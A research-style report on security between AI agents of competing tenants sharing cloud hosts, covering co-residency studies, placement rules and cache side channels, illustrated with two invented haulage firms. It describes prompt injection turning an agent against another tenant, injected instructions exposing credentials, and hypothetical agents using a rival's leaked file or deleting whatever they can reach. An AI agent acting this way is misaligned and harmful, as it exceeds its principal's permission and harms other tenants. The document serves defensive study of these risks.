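# Attacks between AI agents of different principals on shared computing infrastructure

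## Agents, principals and what they share on a host

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by using tools to run commands, open files, search the web or send messages until the task is complete or it reaches a limit. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots largely by their persistence. A chatbot answers one prompt, while an agent carries plans, memory and earlier results through a long task.

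An agent acts for a person or an organisation, its principal. Many principals rent the machines their agents run on, and the company that owns those machines puts many customers on the same equipment. Under some conditions, sharing equipment lets one principal's agent read the data of another principal's agent or change what that agent does, even if the two never exchange a message.

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard US government text, lists "resource pooling" as one of the five essential characteristics of cloud computing. The provider serves many customers from one pool of resources and reassigns those resources as demand changes. Customers generally do not know where their work runs, though they may be able to choose a country or data centre. Each customer is a tenant, whom the provider must keep separate from the others. A host is one physical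 machine, and two tenants are co-resident when their workloads run on the same host at the same time.

A cloud provider has already paid for its servers, so it earns most by running many customers' virtual machines on each one, as Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues explain in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009). A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, and a hypervisor is the program that runs several of them on one host and keeps them apart. Ristenpart and colleagues also warn that a customer's virtual machine might land on the same server as an adversary's. The adversary might then break out through a flaw in the hypervisor or learn secrets through a side channel, which is an unintended signal, such as timing, through which one workload's activity reveals information to another.

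### One request, four layers

Two invented haulage firms, Alder and Birch, compete for the same shipping contracts and rent agents on the same hosted platform. An Alder employee asks the firm's agent to price a bid for a grain shipment. Birch's agent is working on the same tender.

Pirch and colleagues describe what an agent of this general kind does next. The program around the model, often called the runtime or harness, gathers the request, the session's history, any relevant memory and a description of the available tools into a single list of messages and sends it to the model. The model returns text, which may contain a tool call. The runtime carries out the call, appends the result to the list, and sends the whole list again. Alder's agent might repeat this loop a dozen times as it reads the tender, looks up diesel prices, runs a short script to work out a margin, and files the bid.

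The script runs in a sandbox, the restricted environment for the agent's code and commands. Sandboxes vary widely in how strongly they isolate what runs inside them. Ordinary containers on one host share its operating-system kernel. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, provides more separation in its agent service. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, each user session gets its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and AWS destroys the microVM and wipes its memory when the session ends. InfoQ (2026), reporting on a related AWS product, writes that sessions have no shared kernel and "no shared resources". That is a fair description of the kernel and of each session's files, but several microVMs can still run on the same physical machine. Sharing a host this way wastes less capacity because sessions spend much of their time waiting.

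Beneath the sandbox are the processor, with its caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data), and the host's main memory, disks and network links. Ristenpart and colleagues name caches, network queues and the processor's records of recent program branches as things a neighbour might exploit. Providers can choose to share less of this hardware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that virtual machines rented through its EC2 service never share the two cache levels closest to a processor core. Elsewhere, AWS says it pins cores and memory pages to a single customer's machine. These are the provider's own claims, and they don't cover parts that serve the whole host, such as its network link. Pinning also costs the provider revenue, because it can't rent an idle tenant's core to anyone else.

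Every turn of the loop also sends a request from the host to a model server, a machine whose graphics processors hold the model. Sharing this server is hard to avoid, because a large model fills the memory of expensive hardware and a private copy for Alder would sit idle whenever Alder's agent was waiting for a script to finish. The server therefore takes requests from many tenants and computes them together in batches. It may also keep intermediate results for the start of a prompt in a prefix cache and reuse them when another request begins the same way, as OpenAI's developer documentation describes. Agents gain a lot from this cache. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, explains that the model keeps nothing between requests, so the agent resends the full context each time and most of each request is identical to the one before. Alder's margin therefore passes through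 the model server again at every later step of the job.

The last layer is the platform's own services: tools, stored memory and credentials. One tool server can handle calls for many tenants, and one database can hold many tenants' documents, each labeled with its owner. Running a separate copy for every tenant costs more and is harder to maintain, so *Securing the Agent* (2026), a design for business agents that search company documents, aims to protect tenants "without per-tenant duplication". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted platform that keeps login tokens for custom tools in a vault outside the sandbox. When the agent needs an outside service, a proxy fetches the credentials that belong to the session and makes the call, so the agent's code never touches the token. Where such a proxy serves several tenants, their separation depends on the proxy matching each session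 to the right credentials.

Principal and tenant are usually the same party, as they are for Alder and Birch, but they can differ. If Alder sold a price-quoting agent to a hundred small hauliers, it would be one tenant acting for a hundred principals. AWS keeps sessions apart but leaves it to the tenant's software to check which user belongs to which session. A mistake in that check would show one haulier's prices to another, even if every microVM worked as designed.

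### Four routes from one agent to another

An attack can travel between Birch's agent and Alder's in four ways, which differ in what has to go wrong first.

| Route | What the attacking agent does | On the two-firm platform |
|---|---|---|
| Observing a shared resource | Measures delays in its own work and infers a neighbour's activity | Birch's agent gets an unusually quick reply from the model server, a hint that someone else recently sent the same opening text |
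| Interfering with a shared resource | Uses up or disturbs something the neighbour needs | Birch's agent saturates a network link, and Alder's bid misses the deadline |
| Crossing an isolation boundary | Leaves its sandbox through a flaw and reaches the host or another sandbox | Birch's agent opens Alder's working files |
| Misusing a shared service | Sends requests to a service that has access to both tenants | A document search returns Alder's price sheet to Birch's agent |

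Observation is hard to police because it breaks no access rules. Birch's agent touches only its own memory and times only its own requests, so a log of forbidden accesses stays empty. The remedy must be to share less or to make timing less informative. Escaping a sandbox requires a specific flaw, and a patch for that flaw prevents escape until someone finds another. Misusing a service requires no flaw in the sandbox. Even the strongest sandbox does not help Alder if the search tool outside it can read both firms' files. This is the confused deputy problem, in which someone induces a program with wide authority to do what they lack the authority to do themselves. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) examines this problem for agents.

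Attacks also differ in whether they target data or behaviour. In an attack on data, Birch's agent learns something, such as Alder's price. In an attack on behaviour, Birch's agent changes what Alder's agent does. For example, it plants a false note about fuel surcharges in a memory store that both agents read, and Alder's agent bids too high. Security engineers would call the first a loss of confidentiality and the second a loss of integrity. A bid that arrives late because of a flooded link is a loss of availability, which for practical purposes belongs with attacks on behaviour. Observation alone yields only data, but if that data includes a password, the attacker can quickly use it to change behaviour. Alder can sometimes withdraw a bad bid, but it has no way to take back a price that Birch has learned.

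### Who the attacker is

In 2009, Ristenpart and colleagues set out a threat model that carries over to agents with one change. They assume that the provider is honest and that the attacker is an ordinary customer with no special privileges. The attacker can rent many virtual machines, some of which may end up on the same host as a victim. Some attackers will attack any victim whose host they share, while others want a particular victim, which takes more time and money. If Birch wanted to harm Alder, it would be the second kind of attacker.

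Ristenpart and colleagues exclude both hypervisor flaws and dishonest provider staff from their threat model. This report includes software flaws because an honest provider can still run faulty software, and it makes little sense to ignore sandbox escapes when a tenant's whole job is to execute unfamiliar code. Dishonest staff remain outside the model. A principal who distrusts the provider needs other protection, chiefly processors that encrypt a workload's memory.

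Birch's agent can become the attacker in more than one way, but only one requires Birch to be a malicious principal. In that case, Birch instructs its agent to find out what Alder is charging, or rents agents solely for that purpose.

Prompt injection can make Birch's agent snoop on Alder even if Birch never intended it to. Somebody else hides instructions in a document, the model treats them as part of its task, and the agent carries them out. A third haulier could plant such text in an attachment to the tender. The logs would then show Birch's account, and Birch would have to explain the snooping to Alder. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) concludes from this sort of exposure that trusting a cloud agent also requires establishing trust in every outside party that influences its behaviour.

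In the remaining case, nobody intends harm. For example, Birch asks for a competitive price, the shared search tool happens to return a rival's file, and the agent uses it because it helps with the task. Or the agent's script runs short of disk space and deletes whatever it can reach. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) counts "unintentionally misbehaving agents" among the potential attackers, alongside criminals and states. It classifies attackers by the source of intent because that determines where to intervene. Access controls suit a malicious user, and changes to training suit a model that has learned harmful behavior.

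The source of intent matters less for the infrastructure, because a boundary that stops a malicious tenant should also stop a hijacked or reckless agent, and nobody has to work out which it was. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that run computing clusters, treats the agent as an untrusted tenant and requires every guarantee to hold even if the agent is completely compromised. The source of intent matters more for deterrence, because contracts, identity checks and the threat of a closed account may restrain Birch's managers but won't restrain an agent that is following a stranger's instructions.

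### How agents differ from earlier tenants

Much of this would apply to any two cloud customers, but agents differ from conventional customers in four ways. The first is the code they run. A conventional customer mostly runs programs that somebody wrote, tested and chose to install, whereas an agent writes a new script for the task and runs it seconds later, often without a human reading it first.

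That code may be able to reach live credentials. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code inside a session's microVM can obtain the credentials of the role under which the agent runs, and tells customers to keep that role's permissions narrow. An early version of Anthropic's platform had the same problem because it put generated code and credentials in one container. An injected instruction only had to get the model to read its own environment to expose the tokens. With those tokens, an attacker could open new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Anthropic considered issuing more limited tokens, but concluded that this relied on guesses about what an increasingly capable model could not do with them, so it moved the tokens to where the generated code could not reach them.

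Agents also constantly read text from strangers. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents that run on their users' own machines and found that all four put trusted and untrusted material into the same model context. They expect hosted products to have tighter boundaries, but the basic agent loop puts tool results in the same message list as the instructions wherever it runs.

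Agents often run in short-lived environments. In 2009 an EC2 virtual machine stayed on one physical server for its whole life, whereas an AWS agent session, by default, loses its microVM after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total, and the next request starts a new one. Anthropic starts a container only when a tool call needs it, which helped cut the median wait for the first piece of a reply by roughly 60%. Each restart can mean a new placement, which gives an attacker another chance to end up beside a chosen victim. But each stay is shorter, which hinders an attack that needs hours of measurement far more than one that only needs to read a file once.

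### The wider field

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues place problems of this kind in a field they call multi-agent security. They define a multi-agent system as two or more autonomous agents that interact by communicating directly or by modifying a shared environment. Alder's and Birch's agents fit the second part of that definition, if a little oddly, since each alters the state of caches and queues that the other uses but may not know that the other exists. The field's central claim is that security does not compose, meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. Much of the research agenda concerns how agents that communicate directly might secretly collude or pass on malicious instructions. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that many of the threats they anticipate have not yet been widely observed in practice.

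Containment is the part of their agenda closest to Alder and Birch. They propose sandboxes, divided networks and hardware-protected memory to limit how far one compromised agent can reach, and would require every request between agents to carry proof of identity and permission. They concede that this requirement can't guarantee protection against covert channels, and that some attacks may leave no trace a monitor could catch. For high-stakes settings, they therefore want limits on permissions, resources and shared state that cap the damage even when no one detects the attack.

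## How tenants come to share a machine and how placement rules limit it

Birch's agent must be on the same host as Alder's agent before it can time a processor cache they share or flood a network link that Alder depends on. The provider, not either firm, chooses the host, using a program called a scheduler. The scheduler picks a machine each time an agent needs a sandbox, and its rule for picking is the placement policy.

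Every attack that reads another tenant's activity through the processor works only when attacker and victim share a machine, so a placement rule that keeps strangers on separate machines also gives some protection against attacks that nobody has discovered yet, as Agarwal and Ta (2019) point out in *Secure virtual machine placement in cloud data centers*.

### What a scheduler weighs

*Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual placement procedure. The scheduler rules out every host that can't take the new sandbox, for example because it has too little free memory. It then scores the remaining hosts and picks the one with the highest score. Cost, speed and reliability all count toward the score, so each affects which tenants share a machine.

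Many schedulers save money by filling partly used hosts before turning on empty ones, so unrelated tenants routinely share a machine.

Starting a sandbox from nothing, called a cold start, is slower because its software must be fetched and booted. A warm start is quicker because it reuses an environment already running on the host. Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, note that a scheduler tuned for quick starts may also choose the machine that last used the same software image, since a copy may still be on its disk. A tenant's work then keeps returning to the same few hosts, which limits its number of neighbours but lets anyone who learns the pattern predict where it will run.

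A tenant shares machines with more neighbours when the scheduler spreads its service across more hosts. When demand for a service surges, the scheduler starts copies on additional hosts so that no single machine is overwhelmed. Many schedulers also keep copies of one service apart so that a broken machine can't stop all of them.

Providers weigh these aims differently. Varadarajan and colleagues often saw several virtual machines from one account share a host on Google's and Microsoft's clouds. They never saw this on Amazon's cloud, apart from one anomaly in January 2015. A customer would have no reason to notice the difference, and providers generally don't publish their placement rules.

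### Four measurements on public clouds

Ristenpart and colleagues made the earliest measurement, on Amazon's EC2, starting in October 2008. To imitate an attacker who would settle for any victim, they ran 1,785 virtual machines over 18 days and checked whether any shared a host with one of 1,686 public web servers. The machines shared hosts with 141 of the servers, or 8.4%. EC2 tended to reuse the same hosts, so all 1,785 machines landed on 78 hosts, and launching more soon stopped yielding new victims.

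An attacker who targeted one particular victim did better. Ristenpart and colleagues mostly used a recently started virtual machine of their own as the victim and gave the attacker 20 virtual machines per attempt. Twelve of 30 attempts (40%) succeeded, for a few dollars. They suspected that some attempts failed because the victim's host was already full, in which case crowding would protect a victim by accident. The experiments covered the United States region and mainly the smallest type of virtual machine, under a placement policy that is now about 18 years old. Their method of confirming co-residency also relied on features of EC2's network that, according to Zhao and colleagues, no longer help an attacker.

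Varadarajan and colleagues repeated the exercise between December 2014 and February 2015 on EC2, Google Compute Engine and Microsoft Azure, with at least 190 runs on each. They also supplied something the earlier study lacked, a yardstick. Suppose a scheduler places every virtual machine on one of $N$ hosts purely at random. If the victim occupies $v$ hosts and the attacker starts $a$ machines, the chance of at least one meeting is

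$$1-\left(1-\frac{v}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

If machines are placed at random across 1,000 hosts, ten attacking machines have about a 10% chance of sharing a host with at least one of ten victims. With thirty machines on each side, the chance is 60%. The risk was higher on the real clouds. In some settings, ten attacking machines shared a host with at least one of ten victims in every run. These settings included the smaller Amazon and Google data centres, where having fewer hosts makes sharing by chance more likely. With thirty machines on each side, the attacker's best results on all three clouds were also a shared host in every run. A run cost between 14 cents and about eight dollars.

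The study's baseline also overstated the attacker's random chance of sharing a server with the victim. Amazon's smallest data centres reportedly held 50,000 servers at the time. If a scheduler could use all of them, that chance would be about 0.2% with ten virtual machines each for the attacker and the victim. However, the study used mainly one size of virtual machine and a single victim account per cloud, with at most nine runs of each configuration. Varadarajan and colleagues accept that the chosen account might have been unlucky, if a scheduler uses account identity to place work and happened to treat the attacker's account and the victim's alike.

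That possibility mattered in the next study, in which Zhao and colleagues examined Google Cloud Run. This is a "serverless" platform, where the customer supplies code and the provider starts a container for it when requests arrive and removes the container after it has been idle for a while. Of the systems in these four studies, serverless platforms are the closest to the short-lived sandboxes that agents use. The researchers used one of their accounts as the attacker and two others as victims, in three American data centres.

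Cloud Run gives each account a set of preferred hosts. Zhao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could share hosts with a victim in six pairings of victim and data centre. An attacker who knew nothing about the scheduler started 4,800 containers. In four pairings, the attacker's preferred hosts differed from the victim's, and their containers never shared a host. In the other two, the sets happened to overlap, and the attacker shared hosts with 81% and 100% of the victim's containers. An attacker who had studied the scheduler shared hosts with between 61% and 100% of the victim's containers across all six pairings, at an average cost of $23 to $27. Data-centre size gave little protection. In the largest of the three, where the researchers counted at least 1,702 hosts, the attacker occupied 904 at once.

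Zhao and colleagues repeated the test in Cloud Run's newer environment, which puts each container in a lightweight virtual machine, and still shared machines with between 41% and 97% of the victim's containers. A stronger sandbox can limit what tenants do to each other without changing which tenants share a machine. Providers often limit new accounts to a few containers, and raising the limit can take months of steady use, an obstacle the study didn't face. The researchers told Google in August 2023, and Google classed the finding as an abuse risk and passed it to its Trust & Safety team. They recommend that providers hide the hardware details that let customers recognise a host, and adopt schedulers that make co-residency less likely.

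The most recent of the four measurements, *Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025), tested Azure Functions, Microsoft's serverless platform, on its cheapest plan in one American region. The researchers created two accounts and used one to try to share a host with the other. They succeeded in all five trials. On average, the attacking account occupied 230 machines and shared a host with 1.8 of the victim's instances. Its total cost, including preparation, was less than $25.

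With only five trials, a true success rate as low as 55% would still produce five successes in a row about one time in twenty. Both accounts also ran the same test program, which made co-residency easy to confirm, whereas a real victim wouldn't cooperate. The experiment stopped once the accounts shared a machine, so no data leaked.

Microsoft didn't classify the result as a vulnerability and said it already has defences against side channels. Shao and colleagues reply that those defences are separate from the scheduler. Their reply is fair, because if placement does nothing to hinder an attacker, the other defences have to work every time. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *From Colocation to Exfiltration*, report that cloud vendors remain sceptical that attackers can get onto the same machine as a chosen victim. That scepticism looks hard to defend for the platforms in these four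 studies. However, none of the studies measured a platform built for agents, and a provider can change its scheduler without telling anyone.

### A small example

Suppose Alder and Birch share a platform with two other tenants, Cedar and Elm. Each tenant runs three sandboxes, and the provider has four hosts that can each hold three. Under packing by tenant, the scheduler puts each tenant's sandboxes on the same host. Under rotating placement, it assigns one sandbox to each host in turn, starting with Alder's three, then Birch's, Cedar's and Elm's.

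| Host | Packing by tenant | Rotating placement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder, Alder, Alder | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
| 2 | Birch, Birch, Birch | Alder, Birch, Elm |
| 3 | Cedar, Cedar, Cedar | Alder, Cedar, Elm |
| 4 | Elm, Elm, Elm | Birch, Cedar, Elm |

Under packing, no tenant shares a machine with another. Rotation makes every tenant share a machine with each of the other three, and Alder and Birch share two. Both arrangements fill all twelve places on the same four machines, so separating the tenants does not reduce capacity in this case.

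If the scheduler instead filled the twelve places at random, Alder and Birch would share at least one host about 86% of the time.

### Random placement and spreading

Random placement is attractive because it leaves an attacker no pattern to exploit, and it also has a basis in theory. *Co-Location-Resistant Clouds* (Azar, Kamara and colleagues, 2014) gave the first formal treatment that later placement studies build on. It treats placement as a form of bin packing, the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few containers as possible. In the paper's "online" version, the scheduler must place each virtual machine as it arrives, without knowing what will come later. Besides saving space, the scheduler should rarely put an attacker's machines on the same server as the target's.

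*Co-Location-Resistant Clouds* explains that a scheduler can't choose uniformly among all servers, because not every server can take a given virtual machine. As a compromise, the paper proposes a scheduler that keeps a fixed number of servers open and puts each new virtual machine on one of them at random. When a server is more than half full, the scheduler closes it and opens another. The paper's strongest guarantees also require a new cryptographic mechanism, so they don't apply to a provider that adopts only the placement rule.

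Shao and colleagues state more bluntly that "Full randomness in scheduling is unsafe." The formula above reconciles this with Varadarajan and colleagues' use of random placement as their model of a secure policy. Random placement is hard to predict, but an attacker can overcome it by launching enough machines. With 1,000 hosts and ten victim machines, an attacker needs 69 machines for an even chance of sharing a host with a victim and 459 for a 99% chance. Random placement did well in the 2015 comparison because an attacker with ten machines rarely succeeds. In the simulations by Shao and colleagues, a random scheduler spread one customer's ordinary requests across 981 of 1,000 servers.

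Shao and colleagues also simulated a scheduler that groups functions by the software packages they use. Attackers who knew this preference almost always succeeded, while those who relied on the wrong strategy never did. A completely predictable rule therefore protects tenants well only until an attacker works it out. Shao and colleagues suggest keeping the preferences that make functions start quickly and adding a little randomness, but they don't say how much.

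Spreading virtual machines to even out load has the same weakness as random placement, because it also gives each customer more neighbours. The best evidence comes from *How to hide your VM from the big bad wolf?* (Lindemann, 2023), which replayed a month of real demand on Microsoft's cloud in 2019, about 2.7 million virtual machines belonging to 6,687 customers, under 13 placement configurations. Lindemann labelled a random 5% of the customers malicious and counted how many of the others never shared a server with any of them. The proportion was 7.9% when each new machine went to the emptiest active server, 7.5% when it went to a random active server, and 6.8% when machines were packed as tightly as possible. None of these three rules considers ownership, and under each of them nearly all the other customers shared a server with an attacker within the month. Spreading machines much more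 widely did help. A rule that also ignores ownership, but moves on to the next server in a fixed order for each new machine, raised the proportion to 53%, but it needed 30,608 servers on average, about eight times as many as tight packing.

### Packing by tenant

Placement rules that take ownership into account can protect more customers than that with far fewer servers. Several earlier designs try to keep placing a tenant on machines it has used before, or alongside tenants it has already shared a machine with.

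One of them, "previously selected servers first", sends a customer's new machine to a server that has hosted that customer before. When no such server has room, it picks one with few occupants. Agarwal and Ta proposed "previously co-located users first", which depends on a customer's past neighbours rather than its past servers. A new machine may join an occupied server only if the customer has already shared a server with at least one of the occupants. Otherwise, the scheduler places it on an empty server. The reasoning is that sharing with the same neighbour again exposes a customer to nobody new. A customer's first machine goes to a random server already in use. Lindemann's own "known users" rule is looser, and picks the server where the customer has already shared with the largest proportion of the occupants.

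| Placement rule | Servers in use on average | Customers who never met a malicious one |
|---|---|---|
| Tightest packing, ownership ignored | 3,787 | 6.8% |
| Random | 4,264 | 7.5% |
| Emptiest server | 4,684 | 7.9% |
| Azar and colleagues, 20% of servers open | 11,322 | 14.4% |
| Known users | 3,944 | 45.3% |
| Previously co-located users first | 4,580 | 83.9% |
| Previously selected servers first, groups of 20% | 6,164 | 91.6% |
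| One customer per server | 5,231 | 100% |

Giving every customer separate machines takes fewer servers and protects more customers than either the rule by Azar and colleagues or the table's version of "previously selected servers first". The known-users rule likewise needs fewer servers and protects far more customers than random placement or the emptiest-server rule. If we exclude those four worse rules, more protection requires more servers among the four that remain in the table. The known-users rule seems to offer the best trade-off, since it protects more than six times as many customers as tight packing with 4% more servers.

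Lindemann's test is harsh on large customers, because a customer with a thousand virtual machines counts as exposed if even one of them shares a physical machine with an attacker. Counting individual virtual machines instead gives a much smaller gap: tight packing kept 59% of them away from attackers, and the known-users rule kept 75%. The right count depends on the customer. One bad neighbour may be enough to compromise a customer whose virtual machines all hold the same encryption key, but it threatens only one bid if Alder's sandboxes each handle a different one.

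Another weakness is that the "malicious" customers in this test were ordinary customers labelled as malicious, who weren't trying to share a machine with anyone. When Lindemann added attackers who deliberately sought neighbours, "previously co-located users first" gave perfect protection against an attacker with a single lasting account. It did badly against one who kept opening new accounts, because the rule relies on familiarity and a new account has no history. Lindemann proposes checking identities at sign-up and treating a person's second account as the first. Relying on familiarity also means that an attacker who has once been a customer's neighbour can reliably become one again.

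#### The Double-Dip rule

Shao and colleagues designed Double-Dip for serverless platforms, where sandboxes are short-lived.

1. It looks for a host that already runs something for this tenant and has enough room. If there is one, the sandbox goes there.
2. If there is none, the scheduler considers every host with enough room and picks the one that serves the fewest different tenants.

In the example with four empty hosts, this produces the packed column of the table. Alder's first sandbox goes to host 1, and the next two join it. Birch's first sandbox then goes to a host with no tenants, and so on. The scheduler needs only an up-to-date list of the tenants on each host. Shao and colleagues argue that large platforms could keep such a list without much trouble.

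They tested the rule in a simulated cluster of 100 hosts with one victim, giving each attacking account ten attempts and averaging over 1,000 runs. For comparison, they simulated a scheduler that imitates how Google Cloud Run spreads load.

| Attacking accounts | Success under Double-Dip | Success under the comparison scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.781 |
| 20 | 0.203 | 1.000 |
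| 30 | 0.260 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.306 | 1.000 |

Double-Dip cuts the attacker's success to between a ninth and a third of the comparison figure but, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't remove the risk. The small example shows why extra accounts help the attacker. Suppose each of the four tenants runs two sandboxes, so that every host has one free place. A fifth customer must share a host, and has one chance in four of landing next to Alder if the scheduler breaks ties at random. If four new customers arrive, one must land next to Alder, and Birch might own all four accounts. The rule is therefore only as good as the provider's control over who can open accounts, the same condition Lindemann found for familiarity rules.

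The loss of speed is small. On a real cluster of 50 machines, the comparison scheduler achieved the most warm starts and Double-Dip came second, ahead of the scheduler of OpenWhisk, a popular open-source platform. The gap between the first two shrank as the load grew, to 0.39% at the largest setting, with 50 users and 5,000 requests. Packing by tenant and reusing warm environments both send a tenant back to a host it already occupies, which would explain why the loss is small here.

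In a later simulation of 512 hosts, 200 ordinary tenants and one attacker, Shao, Khasawneh and colleagues (*Kumo*, 2026) found that the choice of scheduler changed the rate of co-residency by orders of magnitude. Random placement produced the most co-residency and the most cold starts, while Double-Dip produced no co-residency. However, *Kumo* describes Double-Dip as avoiding hosts that recently held the same tenant, which is the reverse of the original rule's first step. If the simulated code matches that description, the simulation did not test the original Double-Dip. This doesn't affect the result for random placement, which agrees with the earlier study.

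### Separate pools and dedicated hosts

A provider can also divide its hosts into pools and let each pool serve only certain tenants. In the example, Alder and Cedar might share hosts 1 and 2, while Birch and Elm share hosts 3 and 4. Each tenant then has one neighbour, and the two rival hauliers can never share a host. Shao and colleagues think that separate or only partly overlapping pools would make co-residency much harder to achieve without slowing any tenant down. In their tests, a function on Azure never occupied more than four machines, even at about a hundred requests a second, so it has little need for the whole data centre.

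Separating customers into pools requires a way to decide who belongs in which. Lindemann describes a proposal that borrows the Chinese Wall rule from finance, which stops one adviser from serving two competing clients. The provider groups customers whose interests conflict, such as hauliers, into classes and puts at most one customer from each class on a host. Lindemann couldn't test this rule because Microsoft's data doesn't show which customers compete. Agarwal and Ta mention another scheme, in which each customer names its own adversaries. Both schemes would keep Birch's agent away from Alder's if the provider knows that they compete. Neither would keep away a stranger, or Elm's agent after a prompt injection has turned it against Alder.

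A dedicated host is a machine reserved for one customer. In 2009, Ristenpart and colleagues proposed letting customers request machines that only their own or other trusted accounts can use, and pay for the capacity that stays empty. Amazon now sells such an option. In Lindemann's comparison, dedicated hosting was the only placement rule that completely excluded malicious neighbours, but it needed 38% more servers than tight packing.

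For customers with little work, a dedicated host costs far more than a serverless function. Shao and colleagues priced a service that handles 30 million requests a year, each taking a fifth of a second on one processor core. On AWS, it would cost about $17 a month as a serverless function and $323 on the cheapest dedicated host. On Azure, the equivalent figures are about $33 and $444.

Dedicated machines add 38% in one calculation but multiply the bill by nineteen in the other because small customers pay for proportionally more empty space. Ristenpart and colleagues calculated that, with good packing, the overhead need never exceed one physical machine for each type of virtual machine a customer rents. One partly empty host adds little to the bill of a customer who fills two hundred. The service in the price comparison keeps a single core busy for about a fifth of the time, so its only host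 is partly empty. Lindemann's 38% is an average over thousands of customers, including large ones that would fill most of their own machines anyway. A firm like Alder, with one pricing agent, is much closer to the vending-machine service on which Shao and colleagues based their figures.

Every rule that separates tenants leaves some capacity idle, though to a lesser degree. If the four tenants in the example each run two sandboxes, separation keeps four hosts running when tight packing would need only three.

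Separating tenants also concentrates the effect of a host failure on fewer of them. If sandboxes are packed by tenant and host 1 fails, Alder loses all three of its sandboxes and no other tenant loses any. Under rotation, three tenants lose one sandbox each and keep two. The pool that Alder shares with Cedar falls in between, because the scheduler can split their six sandboxes so that neither tenant has all three on one host.

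Overload affects tenants much as breakage does. In the *Kumo* simulations, a hostile tenant flooded a nearly full cluster with legitimate requests. A scheduler that favours hosts with warm environments dropped more of the victim's requests as the flood grew, while the version of Double-Dip tested there, which spreads work out, dropped none. Concentrating a tenant's work protects its secrets from most neighbours but leaves it more exposed to trouble on a single host. A bank might accept that tradeoff to protect its payment keys, while Alder might prefer to use two hosts because its bid is due at noon.

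### What short agent sessions change

None of the studies above measured agent sessions, so what follows is inference from their results and from the session limits that providers publish.

Repeated placement can greatly increase an agent's chance of sharing a host with an attacker at least once. Suppose an attacker occupies 1% of hosts and the scheduler chooses hosts at random. An agent that stays on one host for a month has a 1% chance of sharing it with the attacker. An agent that starts 100 separate sessions in that month has a 63% chance of sharing a host with the attacker at least once. The expected time spent alongside the attacker is 1% of the total in both cases, so frequent restarts make contact more likely but shorter. Lindemann notes the same trade-off in proposals to move virtual machines between servers regularly.

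Double-Dip would probably protect such an agent less well than the simulations suggest, because its first step works only while the tenant has something running. If Alder's single agent goes idle and the platform removes its sandbox, no host is serving Alder when the next session starts. The scheduler then uses the second step, which may give Alder new neighbours every time. A scheduler could keep a record of a tenant's last host for a day or so, as "previously selected servers first" does, but other tenants may have filled that host by the time the tenant returns.

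An agent that splits a job into forty parallel tasks needs forty sandboxes for ten minutes, and the scheduler may have to place them on any host with room. A dedicated host large enough for that burst would sit idle for most of the day, which widens the price gap for small customers. One compromise is to run sensitive steps, such as handling credentials, in a small separate pool and place the remaining tasks wherever there is space.

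The rules above separate tenants but don't separate the principals that a single tenant serves. If Alder sold its price-quoting agent to a hundred small, competing hauliers, packing by tenant would put their sessions on as few hosts as possible. A dedicated host would also put them together, and would cost more. To separate the hauliers, Alder would have to give each one its own account with the provider, or the platform would have to let Alder label each session by principal and use those labels to place sessions.

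Familiarity rules have a similar weakness. They treat a long-standing customer as a safe neighbour, which is reasonable when the attacker is a criminal with a new account. But a hijacked agent runs under an account that may be years old and fully verified, and the attacker did not have to arrange its placement. If Birch's agent has shared hosts with Alder's for a year without incident, a "previously co-located users first" rule will keep placing them together even when a stranger's instructions reach Birch's agent.

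## Leakage between virtual machines through shared processors

When Birch's virtual machine runs on the same host as Alder's, the hypervisor gives each its own region of memory, and the processor blocks ordinary attempts by one to read the other's. But the two machines share a chip, and Alder's work changes what the chip holds in its caches and how it predicts the next instruction. Those changes can speed up or slow down Birch's work. By timing its own operations, Birch's machine can sometimes infer what Alder's machine was doing and, in the worst cases, recover what it had in memory.

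### Contention and transient execution

Each core of a server processor has its own small caches, and the cores share a larger one, the last-level cache. When the shared cache fills up, new data replaces old. If data that Birch's program stored there is gone when the program next needs it, loading it takes longer, and the delay shows that another program has used the same part of the cache.

This kind of leak, called contention, shows where and when a neighbour used memory but not what the memory contained. It is dangerous when a program's memory use depends on a secret. Some old encryption code runs one group of instructions when a bit of a secret number is 1 and another group when it is 0, so an attacker can work out the number bit by bit from the code's cache use. Alder's price for a grain shipment would be much harder to learn this way, because a script that adds fuel costs to wages uses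 the same memory whatever the total.

Transient execution can expose the memory contents themselves. To save time, a processor guesses the outcome of a pending decision and works ahead on that guess. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but some of the data it fetched stays in the cache, where timing can reveal it. The first known flaws of this type, Spectre and Meltdown, became public in January 2018.

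A virtual machine boundary does not by itself stop leaks through cache contention or transient execution. Contention involves no forbidden read, so the hypervisor has nothing to block. In transient execution, the processor may access data before it finishes checking permission, or the hypervisor, which can read far more than any tenant, may fetch the data. Engineers can patch many transient-execution flaws one at a time, but contention is harder to remove because it comes from sharing the cache itself.

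### Cache leakage on Google Cloud Run

Most demonstrations of last-level cache attacks used quiet laboratory machines. An attack on Amazon's EC2 in 2015 recovered encryption keys, but it relied on memory settings and a cache design that clouds have since dropped, according to Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*. They ran their own test on Google Cloud Run, the serverless platform whose placement rules they had already studied.

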